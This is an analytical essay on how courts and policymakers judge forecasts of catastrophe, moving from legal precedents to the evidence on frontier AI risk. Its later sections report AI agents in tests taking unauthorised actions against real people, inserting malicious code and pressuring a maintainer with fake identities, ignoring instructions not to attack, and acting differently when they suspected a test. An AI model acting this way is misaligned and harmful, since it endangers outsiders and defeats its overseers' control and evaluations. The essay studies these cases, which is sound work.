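Opponents of an experiment did better in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). University of California scientists wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria genetically engineered to reduce frost damage. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had approved the test. A group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin warned that the bacteria could spread and displace natural ones.

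The D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the test because the agency had not properly assessed whether it needed to write a full environmental impact statement. But the court lifted the trial judge's wider ban on approving similar experiments. Judge Wright, who had also upheld the limits on lead in petrol, wrote the opinion.

The judges only had to check whether the agency had seriously examined an obvious question. They could do this without deciding whether the bacteria were dangerous, which avoids much of Johnson's dilemma. The Hawaii plaintiffs wanted a similar order, but there was no federal decision about the LHC that a court could usefully suspend. Even if they had won, CERN's existing safety reports would have supplied much of the material for an environmental impact statement. Courts that review procedure can catch neglect, but they will often miss a thorough assessment that reaches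 the wrong answer.

The court order delayed the potato researchers but did not stop genetic engineering, partly because the D.C. Circuit had confined the order to one experiment. The EPA took over the review of field tests of engineered bacteria, and in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) a federal judge upheld the agency's permit for one such test. Scientists sprayed engineered bacteria on strawberries and potatoes in California in April 1987, about three years after the first court order, and found no environmental harm. The frost-fighting bacteria never became a commercial success, but farmers began planting other engineered crops widely in the 1990s and now grow them on roughly 200 million hectares.

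### Where AI differs

In 2009, Johnson listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the technologies that might one day lead to a doomsday case in court. Frontier AI resembles the LHC in that the feared catastrophe has never happened, few outsiders can check the safety arguments, and the developers write many of those arguments. Johnson's questions about error, group loyalty and money also apply to AI developers.

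But CERN denied that there was any danger, while many AI developers say that their own technology could cause a catastrophe. A plaintiff could cite these statements to show that insiders share the fear, which Wagner could not do. The statements are not proof, since a company may benefit from making its product sound powerful, and the plaintiff would still have to explain how a particular model would cause harm.

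In the formula of Ord and colleagues, doubt about an argument can also lower the estimated risk if that estimate is high. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then 70% of 10% plus 30% of 1%, or 7.3%. If the same developer claims that a particular model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, doubt will almost certainly raise the estimate.

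AI developers can test a model for dangerous abilities and learn from small failures, while the LHC's opponents feared a disaster that might come without warning. But physicists could point to stars that had survived similar collisions for millions of years, and AI developers have no such natural experiment.

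## What goes wrong when forecasts of danger are believed too easily?

The judges in the collider cases all declined to act on a forecast of disaster. In other fields, judges have accepted poorly supported forecasts, and people have lost their freedom or their lives as a result. Some of the best evidence comes from psychiatry and national security, where researchers and later courts could sometimes check whether the predicted harm had happened.

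### Predicting violence

In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before the court could sentence him to death, the jury had to find "a probability" that he would commit more violent crimes and remain a threat to society. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him answered hypothetical questions about a man with his history. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute", and the jury decided within an hour.

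In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court that two out of three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence are wrong. The Court still upheld Thomas Barefoot's death sentence, 6–3. Justice Byron White reasoned that the law relies on predictions of behaviour in many other settings, and that defence lawyers could challenge psychiatric predictions in front of the jury. He added that the association did not say psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin et al., 2024) calls the ruling the "most roundly-criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history".

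White had a point, because a forecast that is right one time in three can be useful if far fewer than a third of offenders become violent. It might justify closer supervision. But Grigson had told the jury that he was certain, and jurors may believe a confident doctor over a lawyer who cites statistics. The association expelled him in 1995 for giving this kind of testimony.

A state that locks up everyone it considers dangerous never learns how many of them would have been harmless. The Supreme Court unintentionally created a test of such predictions in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966). Johnnie Baxstrom had finished a prison sentence for assault, but New York kept him in a hospital for the criminally insane without the hearing that other patients received. The Court held that this was unconstitutional, and New York moved 967 patients in similar situations to ordinary mental hospitals.

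Officials had considered the Baxstrom patients among the most dangerous in the state. The sociologist Henry Steadman found that only 20% were assaultive over the next four years. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that by 1970 about half were still in ordinary hospitals, 27% lived in the community and 14% had died. New York had sent only 26 of the 967 back to hospitals for the criminally insane, according to *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* (1973).

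The transfer was an imperfect experiment because many of the patients were middle-aged or older, and hospital staff continued to supervise most of them, which probably prevented some violence. A 20% rate of assault is also substantial. But if the state had held all 967 patients to prevent assaults, about four out of five would have been false alarms. Cocozza and Steadman reanalysed the data and found that age and criminal record were closely related to later violence. These facts would have been a better guide than a general judgement that all the patients were dangerous.

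### Why rare dangers produce false alarms

Even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people will commit a serious attack, and a test correctly flags 95% of them and clears 95% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it flags 95 of the 100 future attackers, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless people. Only 95 of the 5,090 people it flags, or 1.9%, are dangerous.

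The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of the group that is dangerous to begin with. If the base rate were 20%, as among the Baxstrom patients, the same test would be right about 83% of the people it flagged as dangerous. Someone who hears only that a test is "95% accurate" can't tell which situation applies.

A flag that is 98% likely to be wrong can still be useful. In the first example, it raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 1.9%, which may justify a second test but not locking anyone up. If the second test were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 27% of the people flagged by both would be dangerous. The real figure would probably be lower, because tests that rely on the same records often make the same mistakes.

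Later research on predicting violence was more encouraging. Zeiss et al. (1996) cite a study in which 53% of the psychiatric patients whom clinicians expected to be violent were violent within six months, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not worried the clinicians. Violence was common in both groups, so much of the apparent accuracy came from the base rate.

### How sure must a court be before it confines someone?

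In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), four years before *Barefoot*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the usual civil standard of proof was too low for committing someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. That standard would make the patient share the risk of error almost equally with the state, although a mistaken commitment hurts the patient much more than a mistaken release hurts the state.

Burger also rejected proof beyond a reasonable doubt. He thought psychiatry was so uncertain that states might never meet that standard, which would leave some seriously ill people without treatment. He added that doctors and relatives can get a mistaken commitment corrected later. The Court therefore required clear and convincing evidence.

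The uncertainty of psychiatry is an odd reason to demand less proof, since it also makes mistaken commitments more likely. Burger's argument that mistakes can be corrected later is better, but it works only if somebody reviews the patients. New York had held many of the Baxstrom patients for more than a decade. The Court also didn't specify how likely future violence must be to justify commitment.

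### From gravity to imminence

Governments also restrict speech because of what it might lead people to do. In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors did not accuse them of attempting to overthrow it. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions 6–2 in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). The lead opinion adopted appeals judge Learned Hand's test, under which courts decide whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the restriction on speech.

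This is close to the logic of the action threshold and has the same weakness, which is that even a tiny probability can justify prison when the harm is as grave as the violent overthrow of the government. Justice William Douglas objected in dissent that the prosecution had offered no evidence that the party's teaching created such a danger. He called American Communists "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas". Prosecutors went on to charge more than 100 other party members.

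The Court set a much stricter test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had said at a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. The justices unanimously overturned his conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to do so.

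Under this test, a harm's severity cannot make up for its being unlikely or distant. That makes sense for political speech, because when violence is not imminent, other people have time to argue back and the police have time to prepare. It makes less sense for technical information, which can help someone do harm years later.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979 the US government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents.

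In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions for building a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that stopping the article by mistake would restrict the magazine's freedom, but allowing it by mistake could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

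The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November. No public evidence has emerged that the article helped anyone build a bomb, though a government that had used it would be unlikely to say so.

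Warren was right that a nuclear war would be far worse than a delayed article, but the injunction's benefit was only how much it reduced the risk of such a war. If Morland could work out the design from public sources, a foreign government's physicists probably could too. Suppressing the article might have delayed them a little, so the injunction's benefit was much smaller than the harm Warren described.

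### When judges defer on national security

In 1942 the US Army began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast. General John DeWitt had predicted that some of them would commit espionage or sabotage. He called the absence of any sabotage so far "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken", which meant that no evidence could count against his forecast.

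In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold the conviction of a man who had refused to leave. It did so largely because the majority would not second-guess the military. Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in dissent that the Court had only DeWitt's unsworn statement to rely on. Other agencies had already investigated DeWitt's claims that people were signalling to Japanese ships and found no support for them. Government lawyers knew this but did not clearly tell the Court.

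A federal commission later found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by a Japanese American on the West Coast. A judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983, and in 2018 the Supreme Court called its 1944 decision "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

The Court accepted another security forecast in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), this time unanimously. Congress had banned the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The government feared that China would force ByteDance to hand over data on 170 million American users, which China could use for spying or blackmail. TikTok called this unlikely. The Court replied that lawmakers must often make predictions when "complete empirical evidence may be unavailable".

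The evidence against TikTok was much stronger than the evidence in *Korematsu*. TikTok collected a lot of data, Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, and China had a record of gathering data on Americans. The US law also allowed the app to continue under a new owner. But the evidence mostly showed that China could demand the data and might want it, and the Court did not estimate how likely China was to demand it. President Trump then delayed enforcement for a year, until ByteDance gave up control of most of the American business in January 2026. The delay suggests that his administration did not think the danger was urgent.

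### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two federal courts disagreed in 2026 about a forecast concerning the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic let the US military use its Claude models, but its terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

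In a four-page memo, a senior government official, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government did not accuse Anthropic of any actual sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction in March, finding that the government's measures were probably unlawful and were causing Anthropic irreparable harm (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). In August she ruled for the company on most of its claims and said she would make the injunction permanent. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains why the forecast failed. Anthropic had shown that it could not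 access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued that the company might "poison" a future version. But the department and its contractors test each new version before using it, and many other software suppliers could also try to hide something in an update.

Lin concluded that the government was really punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. The government had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand and showed no sign of having seriously considered milder measures. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

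The D.C. Circuit sided with the government in the other case, which concerned a 2018 law on government purchasing. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, giving more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

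The judges may have disagreed partly because the law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers sabotage by "any person". They also differed in how far they trusted the department's prediction. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier, but a poor one for stopping contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. The government conceded that it had no legal authority for that part of Hegseth's order.

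In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal of Lin's March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

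### Should courts ignore very small probabilities?

One way to guard against exaggerated forecasts is to ignore any danger below a minimum probability, however grave. Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, argues that the Supreme Court already does this when security conflicts with liberty, and is right to. He expects officials and judges to overestimate threats from speech because the government usually has more information than the people it wants to silence, as it did in *Korematsu*, and because people tend to exaggerate very unlikely dangers that provoke strong emotions.

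*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) discusses experiments that support the second reason. In one, the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. People gave probability much less weight when they were afraid.

Multiplying the probability of a harm by its gravity does not correct such errors. Suppose officials tell a judge that there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that would kill a million people, when the real chance is one in a million. The judge will expect 100 deaths instead of one. Requiring a minimum probability of, say, 1% would stop the judge from acting on either figure.

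The main objection to requiring a minimum probability is that it also excludes rare catastrophes backed by good evidence. Under a 1% minimum, a court would ignore a well-supported 0.5% chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, although the expected loss is 50,000 lives. Small risks also add up. If each of 100 independent dangers has a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 39%.

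*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure or protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks. American regulators do ignore risks below certain thresholds, but some of these are far below 1%, such as a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, argues that perfectly rational officials would not need such thresholds, and that only the limits of human judgement could justify them.

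Masur's argument is therefore strongest when a government wants to silence or confine someone and controls the evidence. It is weaker when a company controls the evidence about its own product, because the people who know the most about the danger have a reason to understate it. When forecasters have a track record, a judge can check how often they were right and adjust their estimates, which is better than ignoring every small risk. A judge can't do this for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody has a track record of predicting it.

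## How strong is the evidence of frontier AI risk?

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the evidence about the risk comes from recorded incidents, tests of what models can do, experiments on how they behave, expert surveys and forecasts, theoretical arguments, and warnings from the companies that build them. Each kind of evidence supports different conclusions. For example, an incident can prove that a model can do something dangerous without showing how often models do it.

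### The test for expert testimony

American judges use a test to decide which expert evidence a jury may hear. Legislatures don't have to apply it, but its criteria are useful for judging any evidence of danger. In the leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's birth defects. The manufacturer's expert cited more than 30 published studies involving over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused such defects. The families' experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human studies.

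The lower courts excluded the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance is only one consideration under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Judges should also ask whether anyone can test the expert's theory, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the work was peer reviewed. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed chemicals for his lung cancer, and his experts relied partly on studies of baby mice given enormous doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion.

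The families in *Daubert* lost again when their case went back to the lower court. The alarm over Bendectin turned out to be false. Its maker had withdrawn the drug in 1983 because of the lawsuits, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. But the *Daubert* test can also keep out early evidence of a real danger, since a new product has few studies. The Supreme Court told judges to apply the factors flexibly and to let opposing lawyers challenge "shaky but admissible evidence" before the jury.

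### What incidents can prove

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each AI agent (a model that works through a task over many steps) had to find protected data in a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

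A judge would probably admit the UK AISI cybertesting incident as proof that AI agents can take unauthorised actions, because AISI kept full records and Anthropic examined them too. The incident is much weaker evidence of how often they do so. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But AISI had allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so that no permitted solution appeared to exist. Some agents also used material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent.

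As with the cancer risk from methyl bromide, the estimated rate of serious AI incidents depends heavily on what is counted. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It later found a fourth that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The first search implies a rate of about 1 in 47,000, and the last, counting all four cases, implies about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the last search included millions of tasks in which the model had no chance to reach the internet.

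Other developers have had incidents too. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, describe a July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases show that AI agents have acted harmfully outside their instructions, but they don't prove that an agent could cause a catastrophe.

### What experiments and tests can prove

AISI then ran experiments to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation and gave the model up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model continued the attack in every run, although when the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they also explicitly told it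 not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and three other models in 1% to 8%. A later version of Mythos did so in 0.3%, and two models never did.

These experiments are testable because other researchers can repeat them with different models and scenarios. Their error rate is harder to establish because a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in real life, and in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated. A model that thinks researchers are checking its conduct may instead behave better than usual. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but also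 suspected such a check more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much the models' conduct had really improved.

Reassuring results have similar limits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This counts against the idea that frontier models sabotage such work whenever they can. But a model that misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs could still misbehave about 3% of the time, or 30,000 times in a million tasks.

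Capability tests measure what a model can do if someone wants it to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, says that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that other large technology companies and the US government joined them in urging a rapid switch to newer methods.

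Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but a model that fails might have passed with better tools or instructions. In 2026, for example, expert reviewers rejected research papers that frontier agents had written. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, interpret this result as a sign that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. They plan to repeat the test regularly with improved models, which is sensible because the result could soon be out of date.

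The gap between data and conclusion is widest when someone predicts a disaster from a model's abilities. A model that gives expert-level laboratory advice might not enable a novice to make a biological weapon, since the novice would also need materials and practical skill. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In effect, the developers required proof that a model was safe before they would release it without the safeguards. A plaintiff who had to prove danger might lose with the same test results.

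### What surveys and forecasts can prove

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025, and could read each other's reasons and revise their estimates. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions. Their average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, which fell to 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10% with those precautions.

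In the survey, "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to society. American regulators have recently valued preventing one death at about $13 million, so a million deaths would equal about $13 trillion, or 130 times the financial threshold. A government would respond very differently to a 21.5% chance of each outcome, but the survey doesn't separate them.

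This helps explain why forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. They describe their own figures as summaries of belief, not as frequencies checked against events. Experts who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part.

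The survey is at least partly testable. If all its averages are right, the expected number of these 24 kinds of catastrophe that happen by the end of 2030 is at least 2.5. If the risks were independent, the chance that none happened would be at most about 7%, so five years without one would count against the panel's estimates. But the researchers expect the risks to be correlated. If the catastrophes tend to happen together, the chance that none happens could be as high as 78%, and five years without one would be only weak evidence against the estimates.

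Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. In the same tournament, the typical AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The Olympiad result suggests that both groups underestimated AI's abilities, but it doesn't show whose extinction estimate was more accurate.

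A bare probability of doom would therefore be hard to admit under *Daubert*. Suppose an expert testifies, based on general experience, that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Nobody can repeat the method or calculate how often it is wrong, and other experts' answers differ widely. *Joiner* lets a judge exclude an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's word. A 0.01% estimate made on the same basis should be excluded too.

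A forecast of harm from frontier AI would be more likely to persuade a court or agency if the expert broke it into steps, as nuclear engineers do with reactor accidents. The expert could estimate separately the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, that someone tries to misuse it, that the safeguards fail and that nobody stops the attack. Incidents and experiments provide some evidence about each step. The result would still be rough, because the four estimates are multiplied together. If each could be three times too high, the result could be 81 times too high.

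### What theory and developers' warnings can prove

The best-known theoretical argument for AI risk starts from the fact that developers train models largely by rewarding success at tasks. A system that persistently pursues almost any goal may do better if it gains resources, avoids being switched off or deceives people who would interfere. Harmful behaviour could therefore appear without anyone intending it, and more capable systems would carry it out more effectively.

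The July incident fits the first part of this argument. AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, and concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training favours finishing tasks, although they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. A judge might admit the theory as an explanation of what happened in the test, but would find it much harder to admit as proof that a future system will permanently escape human control. That outcome requires several further steps that nobody has observed. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities to escape control in this way, but were improving in relevant areas.

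Some theoretical arguments are reassuring too. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it. This is a good reason to doubt predictions that AI will transform everything within a few years. It is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval.

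Warnings from developers are hard to weigh because developers have both private information and a financial interest. They see test results that outsiders don't. A warning can cost them money by inviting regulation, but it can also advertise a product's power or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic warns about AI more than most developers, and in October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI #192* that Anthropic's message to investors differed from what it says elsewhere.

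In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation to slow frontier development and announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Because the delay held back Anthropic's own work, it is better evidence than a statement that the company takes the danger seriously, but a sincere belief can be wrong. A court applying *Daubert* would probably exclude a general warning without the data behind it, but might admit the internal test results that led to the warning.

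### How much proof should policy require?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that the risks addressed by "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A chatbot that repeats a library book adds little danger, so restricting it would have downsides and little benefit.

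Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of evidence can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. There is also likely to be less evidence of harms that are new or hard to measure, even if they are just as serious as familiar ones.

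Tobacco and fossil fuel interests have used calls for more research to delay regulation. This is a reason to be suspicious when an industry asks for more evidence, but such a request can also be right, since more research cleared both cyclamate and Bendectin.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes *substantive* regulation, such as a ban on an ingredient, from *process* regulation, such as a rule that requires a nutrition label. Casper and his co-authors accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because labels, tests and incident reports produce information. Bommasani's group asked for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal measures, and also supported incident reporting. The remaining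 disagreement is mostly about which measures are highly committal. A reporting rule usually does less damage than a ban if the danger isn't real, but environmental reviews have shown that paperwork can also cause expensive delays.

Casper and his co-authors also criticise the 17 researchers for not disclosing that five of them had ties to companies, including Meta and several AI start-ups. The article later included a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

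People who warn about AI have interests too. AISI would have less reason to exist if the risks were small, safety charities raise money to reduce those risks, and researchers such as Casper would benefit from rules giving outsiders more access to companies' data. Kapoor and his co-authors published their latest views while launching a research organisation based on them. Evidence is more convincing when it embarrasses the people who publish it, as when AISI disclosed that its own mistakes had contributed to the July incident.

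In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the narrower objection that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They argued that forecasters can't calculate the probability from past cases, because none are similar enough, or from theory, because nobody has a good enough one. That leaves personal judgement, which nobody can check for such a rare event.

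A rough probability estimate shouldn't settle a decision by itself, but a government that rejects a precaution is also acting on a view of the probability, even if it never states one. Rough estimates can help when the probability that would justify a precaution lies outside the range of disagreement. Suppose credible estimates of a danger run from 0.4% to 20%. All of them support a cheap precaution that is worth taking above 0.1%, but they can't settle whether to take an expensive one that is worth taking only above 5%.

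In their November 2026 essay with Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They want governments to concentrate more on *resilience*, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. Many resilience measures are worth having whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%, but they help less against a harm that leaves no chance to recover.

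Bengio and colleagues call the problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects accumulates slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel similarly warned that clear evidence may arrive only after governments have lost the chance to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan advised on it, so people on different sides of the dispute contributed to its account of the problem.

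Waiting produces better evidence only if somebody is collecting it. AISI discovered the July incident because a general security system flagged unusual traffic, not because anyone was monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI is now checking earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. The lack of earlier reports was therefore weak evidence that earlier models had behaved well.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The attack rate in AISI's simulations was 60% for Mythos 5 and 0.3% for a later version. A regulator who waited for a journal to publish the first figure might restrict a model its developer had already replaced, and one who relied on the second would be assuming that the next model's rate will be as low.

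## What proof do courts and AI laws now demand?

In 2026 several plaintiffs used much of the same evidence to ask judges to halt frontier AI development. Florida and a group of nonprofits made the broadest requests, and courts had not ruled on either by mid-November.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The case at that stage concerned people who use ChatGPT. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleged that the chatbot had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children dependent on it while OpenAI advertised it as safe. The state sued under its deceptive and unfair trade practices law and for public nuisance, and said it was making no federal claims. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint mentioned a federal law on children's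 privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). A federal judge returned it to state court in September, Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

On 28 September Florida asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that went much further. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI would also have to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate the chatbot is. Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language.

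The evidence about development consists mainly of incidents and warnings. The motion cites the July attack on Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health statistics portal. It also cites a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

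Florida infers a much larger danger from these incidents. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the state crediting "the grace of the Almighty" for the fact that no OpenAI agent has yet shut down a power grid or compromised a water supply. Although a break-in at a statistics portal is some evidence that an agent would attack other systems, it is weak evidence that the agent could disable a power grid.

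Some of the warnings come from insiders. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, said there was "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. The motion also cites an OpenAI essay and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, both of which support enforced slowdowns if necessary. A board member's warning is more persuasive than an opponent's, but a risk can be meaningful at 5%, which would not satisfy a judge who wants proof that harm is likely.

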